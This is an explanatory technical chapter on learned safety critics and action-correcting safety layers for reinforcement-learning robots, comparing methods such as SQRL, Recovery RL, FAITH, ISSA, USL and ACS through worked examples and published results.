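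| Situation | Calculation | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tipping | $\gamma\times0.5\times1$ | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Wobbling | $\gamma\times0.4\times Q(\text{tipping})$ | 0.2 | 0.098 |
| Steady, speeds up | $\gamma\times0.5\times Q(\text{wobbling})$ | 0.1 | 0.034 |

With $\gamma=1$, the values are the true probabilities of a fall. A smaller $\gamma$ gives less weight to later failures, which can hide real danger. Srinivasan and colleagues used $\gamma=0.7$ and a threshold of 0.1 by default. With these settings, the layer would let the wobbling robot walk on despite its 20% chance of falling. A failure certain to happen in seven steps scores $0.7^7\approx0.08$, which is also below the threshold. The cart at 10 m and 9 m/s, which hits the wall 20 steps later even under full braking, would score less than 0.001.

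In practice the probabilities are unknown, so the critic has to learn from recorded steps. For each record, training moves $Q(s,a)$ closer to a target, which is 1 if $s$ is a failure and otherwise $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next state and action. Repeating this over many records spreads the risk estimates back from failures to the states and actions that led to them. The method needs only the records and the failure labels, not the equations of motion.

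### The policy that acts afterwards

The recursion includes the policy's next action, so the risk of an action depends on which policy acts afterwards. Suppose a more careful policy makes the robot crouch when it tips, which lowers the chance of a fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Without discounting, the value for wobbling drops from 0.2 to 0.04, although the robot is the same.

A safety critic trained on all of the robot's past data can overestimate risk. Early in training, the policy is nearly random, so a safe action is often followed by an unsafe one. If the robot then falls, the critic learns to assign a high risk to the safe action as well.

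The opposite error occurs if the critic's estimates are based on a careful policy but the bold one stays in control. Suppose each bold step has a 1% chance of causing a fall, and careful behaviour afterwards would add no risk. The critic estimates the risk of every bold step at 1%, so a threshold of 5% allows them all. After 100 such steps, the probability that the robot has fallen is 63%.

Srinivasan and colleagues avoid both errors by estimating the risk of the policy after the safety layer corrects it. This definition is circular, since the critic determines which actions the layer allows and its risk estimates depend on those actions. They therefore train the critic and the policy together. Their code departs from the definition by drawing the next action $a'$ from the uncorrected policy, because an untrained critic would otherwise reject most safe actions.

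### SQRL

In SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), a method from Srinivasan and colleagues, the robot first practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It then learns the real task with the critic in place.

The layer uses the critic for action masking. It samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold and picks one of the rest. If all of them exceed the threshold, it executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but earned little reward for the rest of the episode. During pre-training, the layer instead prefers actions just below the threshold, because they are the most useful for training the critic to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe actions.

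Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them. It fell into the lava in only 1% of cases while learning the final task. In the second, a four-legged robot pre-trained to walk at 0.3 m/s had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with the standard algorithm SAC, which had the same pre-training but no critic. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in pre-training. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but it performed the task better with SAC, and Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that the critic could be overly cautious.

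These counts leave out failures during pre-training, which lasted between 50,000 and a million steps.

The threshold changed the behaviour as intended. On the bridge task, with noise added to the actions, the point took the longer route at a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits at 0.2.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

A safety layer can accept unsafe actions even if its critic's errors average zero, because it is more likely to accept actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Suppose five actions each have a true risk of 0.2, and the critic estimates their risks as 0.05, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.35, which average 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the layer accepts only the first action, whose true risk is four times the estimate. If the critic added 0.1 to every estimate, the layer would accept none of the actions.

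Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate risk. They add a second term to the usual squared error:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right).$$

Here $y$ is the target from the recursion and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. This term lowers the estimated risk of actions in the data and raises that of actions the current policy $\pi$ would choose. If the critic could fit each state and action separately, setting the derivative to zero would give

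$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\beta(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the recorded data in that state.

With $y = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, if the policy would choose an action 60% of the time but the action makes up only 20% of the data, the action's estimate rises to 0.2. If the two shares are equal, the estimate stays at 0.1. An action that is more common in the data than in the policy gets a lower estimate, so the method does not overestimate every risk. But if the targets are correct, the average estimate over the policy's actions is never too low. The critic raises its estimates most for actions that the policy has started to favour and the machine has seldom tried.

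During training, the layer draws up to 100 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold depends on recent experience:

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\text{recent failure rate}),$$

where $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode. If recent failures exceed $\chi$, the threshold is negative, and no action with a non-negative estimate passes. The layer then executes the least risky action it has found.

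Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, each new policy's chance of failure is at most

$$\chi+\eta+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,k\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma}-D\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a limited sample, and $D$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk. The fraction inside the brackets accounts for the change in the policy and grows with $\delta$, the largest permitted update, and $k$, the largest change in risk that the new policy's actions can cause in any state.

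The change in the policy can make the bound very large. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $k=0.01$, the fraction is about 0.14 and adds about 14 to the bound, which makes it useless as a bound on a probability. An overestimate of $D=0.14$ would cancel this addition. The bound is therefore informative only if the updates are very small or the critic is pessimistic enough.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing an upright block without toppling it and a four-legged robot learning to walk. The permitted failure probability was 3%, and each method ran with four random seeds. The conservative critic reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Two of the other methods also eventually brought failures close to zero, but took longer.

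When Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted probability of failure to zero, the robots still failed quite often early in training, because the critic had not yet learned to recognise danger. They note that avoiding every failure is impossible when the critic has no earlier data and failures are its only signal.

### Switching to a recovery policy

SQRL and the conservative critic both search among actions sampled from the task policy. This search fails when the policy almost never produces a safe action. Suppose the cart's policy draws its acceleration from a normal distribution with a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Full braking is 12 standard deviations from the mean, so the layer will not find it in 100 draws or even a billion.

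*Recovery RL* uses the same recursion for the critic but trains a second policy, which ignores the task and learns only to lower the estimated risk. If the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action exceeds the threshold, the layer executes an action from this recovery policy instead. This is a form of action replacement in which the failsafe controller is learned rather than designed by an engineer. The critic estimates the risk of the two policies together, including the switching between them.

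Before the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations. These examples can come from earlier tasks or from data collection supervised by a person. They don't have to show the robot succeeding at anything.

The 2020 experiments compared the method with five others on six simulated tasks. In one, an arm had to pull a block out from among others without toppling them, and it learned to nudge the block clear before grasping it. A physical surgical research robot also had to avoid obstacles using images from an overhead camera. *Recovery RL* reports that the method traded off violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on the physical robot. These ratios combine successes and violations, so a high ratio does not mean that violations were rare.

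### Critics with and without a dynamics model

All the critics so far take the action as an input. A critic that scores only states needs a dynamics model to rank actions. If the cart is 9 m from the wall and moving at 8 m/s, 0.1 s of coasting leaves it at 8.2 m, still moving at 8 m/s, while 0.1 s of full braking leaves it at 8.22 m, moving at 7.6 m/s. The model must predict these two states before a state critic can compare them, whereas a state-action critic learns the difference from recorded steps.

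In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) compared the two designs on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Their critics predict whether the robot will get through the next $H$ steps without a failure. They learn this from recordings in which the outcome is known, without using the recursion. Five networks make separate predictions, and the layer relies on the more pessimistic ones.

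The layer then applies a condition similar to a barrier function. In one step, the safety score may fall by at most half the amount by which it exceeds a margin of 0.5, so a score of 0.9 may drop no lower than 0.7. The layer approximates the action's effect on the score as linear and corrects the action with a closed-form solution much like that of Dalal and colleagues. A slack term weakens the correction when the five networks disagree.

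With the state critic, the layer obtained the effect of an action from the robot's simulator, which can also calculate how the next state changes with the action. With the state-action critic, it used only the network. Ju and colleagues trained both critics on flat ground with randomly varied physical properties, and tested them on flat and uneven ground. The test disturbances were a sudden push, twice as strong as in training, and random noise added to the policy's actions, with a standard deviation of half the action range.

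When the robot was pushed, the state-action critic kept it upright more often than the state critic with the simulator. On uneven ground, the simulator's predictions no longer matched the robot's motion. In one recording, the safety score of the predicted state fell to about 0.5 while that of the actual state stayed close to 1, and the layer made unnecessary corrections. The state-action critic was slightly better when action noise was rare, but the state critic with the simulator was better when it was frequent. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the state-action critic taking the action as a direct input, which makes it more sensitive to extreme actions. They plot these results without giving figures for the gaps.

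The comparison shows that a critic trained on varied data can do better than a layer with an inaccurate model. The simulator kept its standard settings while the robot's surroundings changed, so the critic was not compared with a layer that had an accurate model. The state-action critic also depended on the simulator, which produced all its training data.

Ju and colleagues also tried horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, and 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best balance. With one step, the layer reacted too late to strong disturbances. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered the reward and sometimes the success rate. However, their list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, so it is unclear which value the main experiments used.

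### A penalty that does not fade

Discounting makes distant failures look harmless, as it did for the cart. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, correct for this in the reward. Their critic learns from a separate safety reward, which is between 0 and 1 at every safe step and larger further from danger. If the machine enters the unsafe region at step $t$, it receives

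$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^{t}(1-\gamma)}.$$

Discounting multiplies this by $\gamma^t$, so seen from the start of the episode, the penalty is always $-1/(1-\gamma)$, however late it comes.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is worth −100. The rewards collected before a failure always add up to less than 100, so the total is negative whenever failure is unavoidable. A fixed penalty of 100 would not guarantee this. If the failure came at step 100, discounting would shrink the penalty to about 37, while the earlier rewards could add up to 63, so a state where failure is unavoidable would look safe. Thomas and colleagues found the same effect of delay when they calculated how large a penalty has to be.

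The filter lets an action through if its value is above a threshold and otherwise executes the action with the highest value. The threshold is zero in theory, but for a learned critic, Sue and colleagues raise it until the filter is safe in tests.

The filter was tested on a simulated car that had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

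| Method | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive training | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Large penalty in the reward | −2.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | 2.8 | 100% |
| Task policy with filter | 7.1 | 100% |

The filter earned the highest return of the three methods that had no violations, about 4 more than the Lagrangian method. The standard deviation across seeds was 3.4 for the filter and 2.3 for the Lagrangian method. The threshold in this test was about 67. The filter also kept three policies it had not trained alongside, including a random one, safe in every episode, and a fourth safe in 98.8% of episodes.

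The real-world test used a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The limb cools only passively, and Sue and colleagues considered its motion too complicated to model with equations. They instead trained the critic in a simulator learned from random movements. The filter had to keep the limb within 30° of vertical, but the simulator's typical error was about 15°, half that limit. The limb stayed within the limit only after they raised the threshold to 90, which made the filter very conservative.

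### FAITH and the least harmful action

A failure probability does not distinguish a light touch from a serious collision. FAITH, the method of Zhang and colleagues, instead predicts the worst harm that will occur. The designer supplies a harm function $h(s)$, which is positive during a violation and larger for a more severe one. (This $h$ has the opposite sign to a barrier function.) The critic satisfies

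$$Q_h(s,a)=\max\left\{h(s),\;\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\right\}.$$

The maximum keeps the worst moment on the path, and the minimum assumes the best possible actions from the next step on.

If the wall in the cart example is replaced with a painted line that the cart must not cross, harm can be defined as the cart's distance past the line, which is negative before the line. At 10 m and 8 m/s, full braking stops the cart 2 m short, so the lowest achievable peak harm is −2. At 9 m/s, the cart overruns the line by 0.125 m, so the lowest achievable peak harm is 0.125. The stopping-distance barrier has the same values with the sign reversed. FAITH learns to approximate the lowest achievable peak harm from experience, without equations of motion.

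A second network learns the least harmful action in each state, which the recursion needs for its minimum. A third network is the filter itself. It takes the state and the proposed action and returns the corrected one. Training minimises

$$\|a_{\text{exec}}-\pi(s)\|^2+\lambda\,\max\left(0,\;Q_h(s,a_{\text{exec}})+m\right),$$

where $m$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ is a large weight. If some action is safe, the filter learns to make the smallest correction that removes the second term, which approximates action projection.

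If no action is safe, the second term is positive for every action. Because $\lambda$ is large, the filter then chooses an action close to the one with the least predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predicted harm of an exact minimiser exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the squared width of the action range divided by $\lambda$. The cart's accelerations span 8 m/s², so with $\lambda=1000$ the excess is at most 6.4 cm. In the irrecoverable state at 9 m/s, where projection has no solution, the filter would brake hard without a separate rule.

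In the main test, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to keep its whole body out of a protected area that represented a nearby person. Falling over did not count as a violation. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a barrier filter that treats the robot as a point moving exactly at the commanded velocity. The filter's rate constant sets how quickly the robot may approach the area.

| Task and filter | Safe episodes | Return |
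|---|---|---|
| Walking, no filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Walking, barrier filter (rate 0.1) | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Walking, barrier filter (rate 1) | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Walking, FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 |
| After a push, no filter | 21.53% | 123 |
| After a push, barrier filter (rate 0) | 84.52% | 116 |
| After a push, FAITH | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, FAITH had about two violations in 4,096 episodes. The barrier filter with a rate of 1 had about twelve and earned almost the same return. FAITH's advantage over this simple model was therefore small, at least when the robot started at rest.

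After a strong push, the robot with FAITH gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. In the episodes where every method violated the limit, its body entered the area by an average of 0.153 m, compared with 0.165 to 0.175 m for the barrier filters and 0.253 m without a filter. The results varied widely between episodes, so they are only weak evidence that FAITH does better than the barrier filters. Zhang and colleagues also showed both behaviours on a real humanoid, but did not measure how often they succeeded.

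### What a critic needs instead of equations

A critic needs examples of failure, whereas an engineer with equations of motion can derive a barrier without them. The cart's barrier, for example, follows from the braking limit alone. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest collecting failures in simulation, with the robot moving slowly, with a person standing by, or from existing records such as those of car accidents.

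Training also has to keep using these examples. As the policy improves, failures become rare, and a critic trained on recent data can lose its ability to recognize them. Ju and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe records separately and draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe ones. This makes the critic more cautious but inflates its risk estimates. If only 5% of all recorded steps are unsafe, raising their share to 80% multiplies the odds of failure by 76, so a state with a true risk of 1% would appear to have a risk of 43%.

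The data must cover dangerous states and the actions that lead out of them. A task policy that never brakes hard produces no data on hard braking. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues let their backup network control the robot in some training episodes. In a test on a simple cart-like system, leaving out these episodes reduced the share of safe episodes from 100% to an average of 84%, with large differences between seeds.

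Finally, the machine has to behave much as it did when the data was recorded. Srinivasan and colleagues changed their walking robot's foot friction by 25% after pre-training, and SQRL still worked. But a known change is harder to account for in a critic than in a barrier. If the cart's brakes weaken, an engineer can correct the barrier's braking limit, but a critic needs new data or retraining in a corrected simulator. A state critic with a dynamics model has the same problem, because its scores also depend on how well the cart can brake later.

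### Why a low estimate is not a guarantee

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that masking keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold, but they state that their experiments do not rely on the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that the pre-training data cover every state and action that occurs later. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold, which excludes actions with a small risk of immediate failure. Finally, every non-failure state must have an action that can lead to another non-failure state. In a system without randomness, this rules out irrecoverable states, so the proof does not cover the cart.

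Sue and colleagues' guarantee also requires the optimal critic. Zhang and colleagues state that FAITH has no formal guarantee because of discounting, a finite $\lambda$ and learning errors.

A safety critic's risk estimates remain somewhat uncertain even when it is trained on a large amount of relevant data. If an action has a true failure risk of 3%, there is about a 5% chance that 100 recorded attempts contain no failures. Those attempts would give a critic trained on them no evidence of a risk above zero. The critic also outputs estimates for states unlike any in the data, where no recorded attempts support them.

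Test results for learned critics also need careful reading. Ju and colleagues report that their critic classed 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground, and classed 6 to 7% of safe episodes as unsafe. The reported overall accuracies, 62% and 58%, are too low to be consistent with these error rates. By either measure, the critic sometimes predicted safety shortly before the robot fell.

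## Finding a safe action by sampling or gradient steps

A safety critic or simulator checks one action at a time. If the policy's proposed action fails the check, the layer has to find one that passes, preferably close to the proposal. A formula gives the closest safe action when the constraint is linear, but with a neural network or simulator the layer usually has to search. It can do this by testing sampled actions, or by starting from the proposal and taking gradient steps that reduce the predicted cost.

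### Why the formula no longer works

In the linear layer, the slope $g(s)$ is the same for every action, so the layer knows the direction of the correction in advance. Suppose instead that the predicted signal is a general function $c(s,a)$. The same derivation then gives

$$a^* = \pi(s)-\lambda\,\nabla_a c(s,a^*),$$

where $\nabla_a c$ is the slope of the signal with respect to the action. The unknown action $a^*$ now appears on both sides, because the slope depends on the action at which the layer measures it. For most functions there is no formula for the solution, and several actions may satisfy the equation without being the closest safe one.

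The safe actions may also form separate regions. Suppose a robot drives in a straight line and a post stands 2 m ahead. The action is the heading, from −1 to 1 rad. To pass the post with 0.5 m to spare, the robot has to turn at least 0.25 rad to either side. Headings of −0.3 and 0.3 rad are both safe, but their average leads into the post. A linear constraint can cut the range of headings at only one point, so it cannot describe both safe regions.

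### Rejection sampling

The simplest search draws random actions and executes the first one that passes the check. Let $p$ be the share of draws that are safe. The first draw succeeds with probability $p$, and otherwise the search starts again, so the expected number of draws $E$ satisfies

$$E = 1+(1-p)E, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E=\frac1p.$$

If 5% of draws are safe, the layer needs 20 draws on average to find a safe action. A limit of 100 draws is not quite enough, because all of them fail with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A layer that has to correct ten actions a second would fail to find a safe action about once every 17 seconds.

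The share of safe actions, $p$, can shrink quickly as the number of controls grows. If a machine has 12 controls and half the range of each is safe, independently of the others, then $p=(1/2)^{12}=1/4{,}096$. In 100 draws, the layer would find a safe action only 2.4% of the time. But if the only limit is one that rules out half of all actions, $p$ is $1/2$ however many controls the machine has.

Finding the closest safe action by sampling is much harder than finding a safe action. Suppose an action has 12 controls, each ranging from −1 to 1, and one safety limit rules out half of all actions. Uniform sampling finds a safe action in two draws on average, but at most one draw in a trillion is within 0.1 of the closest safe action in every control. A layer that executes the first safe draw may therefore change the policy's action far more than necessary.

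### ISSA's search for the boundary

If the proposed action is unsafe, the closest safe action lies on the boundary of the safe action set. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2021) uses this fact in its implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA). ISSA draws several random directions and searches for the boundary along each one, starting from the proposed action. It takes a small step, uses a simulator to check whether the new action is safe, and doubles the step until it reaches a safe action or leaves the permitted range. If it reaches a safe action, it locates the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between that action and the last unsafe one. Of the boundary points it finds, ISSA executes the one closest to the proposed action.

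Suppose the policy proposes a heading of 0.05 rad in the post example, and the first step is 0.05 rad. To the left, ISSA tests 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 rad, and finds that 0.40 rad is safe. It then halves the interval five times to locate the boundary near 0.25 rad to within 0.01 rad. To the right, it tests 0, −0.10 and −0.30 rad and finds the other boundary near −0.25 rad. After 16 queries, ISSA chooses the left turn because it changes the proposed heading by 0.2 rad instead of 0.3 rad.

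With more than one control, random directions rarely point at the closest safe action. If the boundary is straight, a correction along a direction 60 degrees from the shortest route is twice as large as necessary. The growing steps can also jump over a narrow safe region. In the example, a safe region between 0.22 and 0.38 rad would lie between two tested headings.

If no direction leads to a safe action, ISSA tests a grid of actions and makes the grid finer until it finds one. It then searches along the line between that action and the proposed action. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this takes a finite number of steps if the safe action set contains a small cube, even if the set consists of separate regions. That number can still be too large, because a grid with ten points per control has 100 points for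 two controls and a trillion for twelve.

### ISSA's safety index

ISSA uses a simulator to predict the next state, but it also needs a test of whether that state is recoverable. The designer provides this test as a safety index, a function of the state that is positive in dangerous states. An action passes if the index will be at most zero after the step or, when the index is already positive, if it does not rise.

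For a robot that has to avoid obstacles, the index is

$$\phi=\sigma+d_{\min}^{\,n}-d^{\,n}-k\,\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $\dot d$ is its rate of change and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest permitted distance. The designer chooses the margin $\sigma$, the exponent $n$ and the weight $k$. The last term raises the index when the robot is approaching the obstacle.

The parameters have to guarantee that some available action always passes. With $n=1$, Zhao and colleagues' design rule reduces to

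$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\text{top speed}}{\text{braking limit}}.$$

If the cart has a top speed of 8 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², $k$ must be at least 2 seconds. Even with no extra margin, the cart must then stay at least 2 seconds' travel from the wall, which is 16 m at 8 m/s and 8 m at 4 m/s. The stopping-distance barrier allows it much closer, because the cart can stop from these speeds in 8 m and 2 m.

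ISSA is called model-free because it needs no equations of motion, but it still needs a simulator and the limits on speed and braking. The design rule covers only robots that move in a plane, treats the robot and obstacles as circles, and assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at a time. The 2021 proof assumed a negligible time step, and the 2024 version extended it to controllers that act at longer intervals.

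One of the 2021 tests shows why the index must include the approach speed. Zhao and colleagues plotted how each action would change the index in a randomly chosen unsafe state. When the index contained only the distance, no action lowered it. When it also included the approach speed, some actions lowered it, and a larger $k$ increased their number. However, a larger $k$ made the robot more cautious and reduced its reward.

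### ISSA in Safety Gym

The 2021 experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. A robot with two controls had to reach a goal, or push a box to it, while avoiding marked hazards or fixed pillars. ISSA had no violations in these tests, and its policies earned about 95% of the reward of earlier safe learning methods, which violated the limits. It also had no violations on a four-legged robot with 12 controls.

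The linear layer of Dalal and colleagues failed to reduce violations during training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear dynamics and the lack of any guarantee that a safe action exists. But ISSA could query the environment's simulator before every correction, which gave it a large advantage over the linear layer, which had only a model fitted to earlier data.

More search directions improved the result but took longer:

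| Directions | Computing time (relative) | Reward (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reward stopped improving beyond ten directions. The simulator used 98% of the computing time, so running the queries in parallel or replacing the simulator with a faster learned model would save the most time.

### Testing whole sequences of actions

A filter doesn't need a safety index if it simulates far enough ahead. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) simulates the proposed action, then simulates $N$ random action sequences from the resulting state. If at least one sequence avoids every failure, the filter executes the proposed action and stores the safest sequence as a fallback. If all of them fail, it executes the next action of the fallback it stored earlier. This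 is action replacement rather than projection, because the filter doesn't search for the safe action closest to the proposed one.

The filter may override a harmless proposal because none of its samples happened to be safe. Park and colleagues limit this risk by choosing

$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\beta+1\right).$$

If more than a share $\epsilon$ of the sequences the filter could draw are safe, the probability that it still overrides the proposal is at most $\beta$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$, the formula gives 757 sequences. The rejection-sampling calculation gives only 350, because $0.9^{350}$ is already below $10^{-16}$.

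This guarantee limits needless overrides but does not limit crashes. Safety depends on having a stored sequence to fall back on, as in a predictive filter. It again requires an exact dynamics model without random disturbances, and sequences that end in a state where the machine can stay safe. The first proposal must also pass the filter's check, because the filter has no fallback before then.

The guarantee also depends on how the filter draws its sequences. In the post example, if all the samples turn right and a wall blocks that side, the filter finds no safe sequence even though the left side is open. Park and colleagues reduce this problem with Stein variational model predictive control. It starts with 12 candidate sequences and moves them towards safer outcomes in five rounds, while a repulsion term keeps them apart. The filter then draws its samples around these candidates, so some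 can pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

Park and colleagues compared this with the cross-entropy method, which draws all its samples around a single sequence. In a simulated obstacle course, the robot reached its goal with the new method but got stuck with the cross-entropy method. They also tested both filters at every position on a fine grid, with the robot's speed and heading fixed. With 757 samples, the new filter overrode the proposal at 4,672 positions and the cross-entropy filter at 5,730. Increasing the new filter's samples from 379 to 7,569 reduced its overrides by only about 4%, so the source of the samples mattered more than their number.

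A second test simulated an intersection without traffic lights, where a learned policy controlled every car's speed. Without the filter, collisions occurred in 4 of 100 cases when there were three cars, 12 when there were four and 15 when there were five. The filter prevented all of these collisions, but with five cars it intervened in 38 cases, more than twice the 15 that would otherwise have ended in a collision. The cars followed fixed paths with simple equations of motion, so the test does not show how well the filter works with an inaccurate model.

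### Gradient steps in the Unrolling Safety Layer

Neural networks are differentiable, so a layer that uses a critic can calculate which change to the action would lower the predicted cost fastest. The Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) present in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, does this repeatedly:

$$a^{k+1}=a^k-\frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\nabla_a\max\left(0,\;Q_c(s,a^k)-\delta\right).$$

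Here $Q_c$ is a critic that estimates the discounted sum of future costs, and $\delta$ is the limit on that sum. $Z_k$ is the largest component of the slope, so at each step the control with the most influence changes by exactly $\eta$. Once the predicted cost is below the limit, the slope is zero and the action stops changing.

In the earlier temperature example, the proposed action is $(1,\,0)$, the predicted temperature is 0.3 too high and the slope is $(0.5,\,0.2)$. With $\eta=0.05$, each step changes the action by $(-0.05,\,-0.02)$ and lowers the predicted temperature by 0.029. After 11 steps the action is $(0.45,\,-0.22)$, slightly past the exact projection of $(0.483,\,-0.207)$.

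If the cost is curved, the gradient steps can end at an unsafe action. Suppose a wall leaves a gap to the right of the post that is too narrow for the robot. The predicted cost is lower in the middle of the gap than on either side of it, but still above the limit. If the proposal points slightly to the right of the post, the steps lead into the gap and stay there, although there is plenty of room on the left. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the steps do not always reach even a local optimum. They also allow at most 20 steps of 0.05, so a control that ranges from −1 to 1 can move by at most half its range.

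They therefore train the policy with a penalty on the predicted cost, so that its proposed actions are nearly safe before correction. In a test with a four-legged robot that must stay below a speed limit, the unconstrained policy exceeded the limit in 95% of steps. The gradient correction alone reduced this to 39%, the penalty alone to 5%, and the two together to 0.6%.

Zhang and colleagues compared USL with the linear layer on six simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. The cost rate is the share of steps with a violation after training.

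| Task | Cost rate, linear layer | Cost rate, USL | Return, linear layer | Return, USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 12.7% | 0.6% | 936 | 966 |
| Balancing a pole | 7.0% | 0.0% | 223 | 228 |
| Quadrotor on a circular path | 18.8% | 0.2% | 206 | 242 |
| Safety Gym navigation | 5.2% | 1.5% | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Driving in traffic | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

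USL had fewer violations on every task, though in Safety Gym it earned less than half the return. The costs were again either 0 or 1, which a linear model represents poorly. Part of USL's advantage also came from the penalty, since on the speed task its gradient correction without the penalty did worse than the linear layer.

USL's repeated steps make it slower than the linear layer, taking 2.5 ms to choose an action instead of 0.8 ms. Most corrections needed no more than five steps, so lowering the limit of 20 would save time with little loss of safety.

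### Quasi-Newton steps in ACS

A gradient gives the direction in which to change the action but not how far to change it. A Newton step also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose the predicted cost exceeds its limit by $a^2-0.04$ and the policy proposes $a=1$. Fixed steps of 0.05 take 16 iterations to reach the nearest safe action, 0.2. A full Newton step subtracts the slope divided by the curvature, $2/2=1$, from the action. This moves the action to 0 in one step, but 0 is the action with the lowest predicted cost, not the nearest safe one.

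*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a method called Adaptive Chance-Constrained Safeguards (ACS). Calculating the exact curvature takes a lot of computation when there are many controls, so ACS uses L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that estimates the curvature from recent changes in the slope. As in USL, training already penalises the policy for predicted violations, so the search usually starts close to a safe action.

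ACS limits how much an action may change the estimated risk. If $V(s)$ is the risk in the present state and $A(s,a)$ is the expected change in risk due to the action, the simplest version of the condition is

$$A(s,a)\;\le\;\alpha-V(s).$$

Chen and colleagues set the tolerance $\alpha$ to 0.2, which lets the policy take some risks in safe states but makes it recover in dangerous ones. If the present risk is 0.1, an action may raise it by up to 0.1, but if the present risk is 0.5, the action must lower it by at least 0.3.

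They compared ACS with the linear layer and USL in simulation. The table shows cost rates over 20 episodes after training.

| Task | Linear layer | USL | ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 8.7% | 9% | 1.6% |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 24% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Humanoid reaching for a fruit | 8% | 4% | 0.7% |

ACS had the lowest cost rate of the three on each task. USL did no better than the linear layer on the speed task, although it had done far better on a similar task in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on the implementation and settings.

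Chen and colleagues' results suggest that ACS takes longer per action than the linear layer or USL, although they present it as a fast method. They report the cost rate multiplied by the computing time, and dividing this by the cost rate implies that on the speed task, ACS took roughly 25 times as long as the linear layer and four times as long as USL.

They also tested ACS without the linear layer on two real robots, for 50 episodes each. An industrial arm had to pick a fruit without hitting a moving obstacle, and a humanoid had to reach for a fruit with a natural arm movement. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, used here without a safety layer. The conservative critic is Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method.

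| Method | Arm: success | Arm: collisions | Arm: iterations | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: collisions | Humanoid: iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 86% | 3.6 | 0 | 64% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Conservative critic | 42% | 1.74 | 4.0 | 44% | 0.62 | 4.6 |
| USL | 56% | 0.88 | 2.6 | 52% | 0.48 | 9.0 |
| ACS | 62% | 0.24 | 1.9 | 50% | 0.28 | 6.8 |

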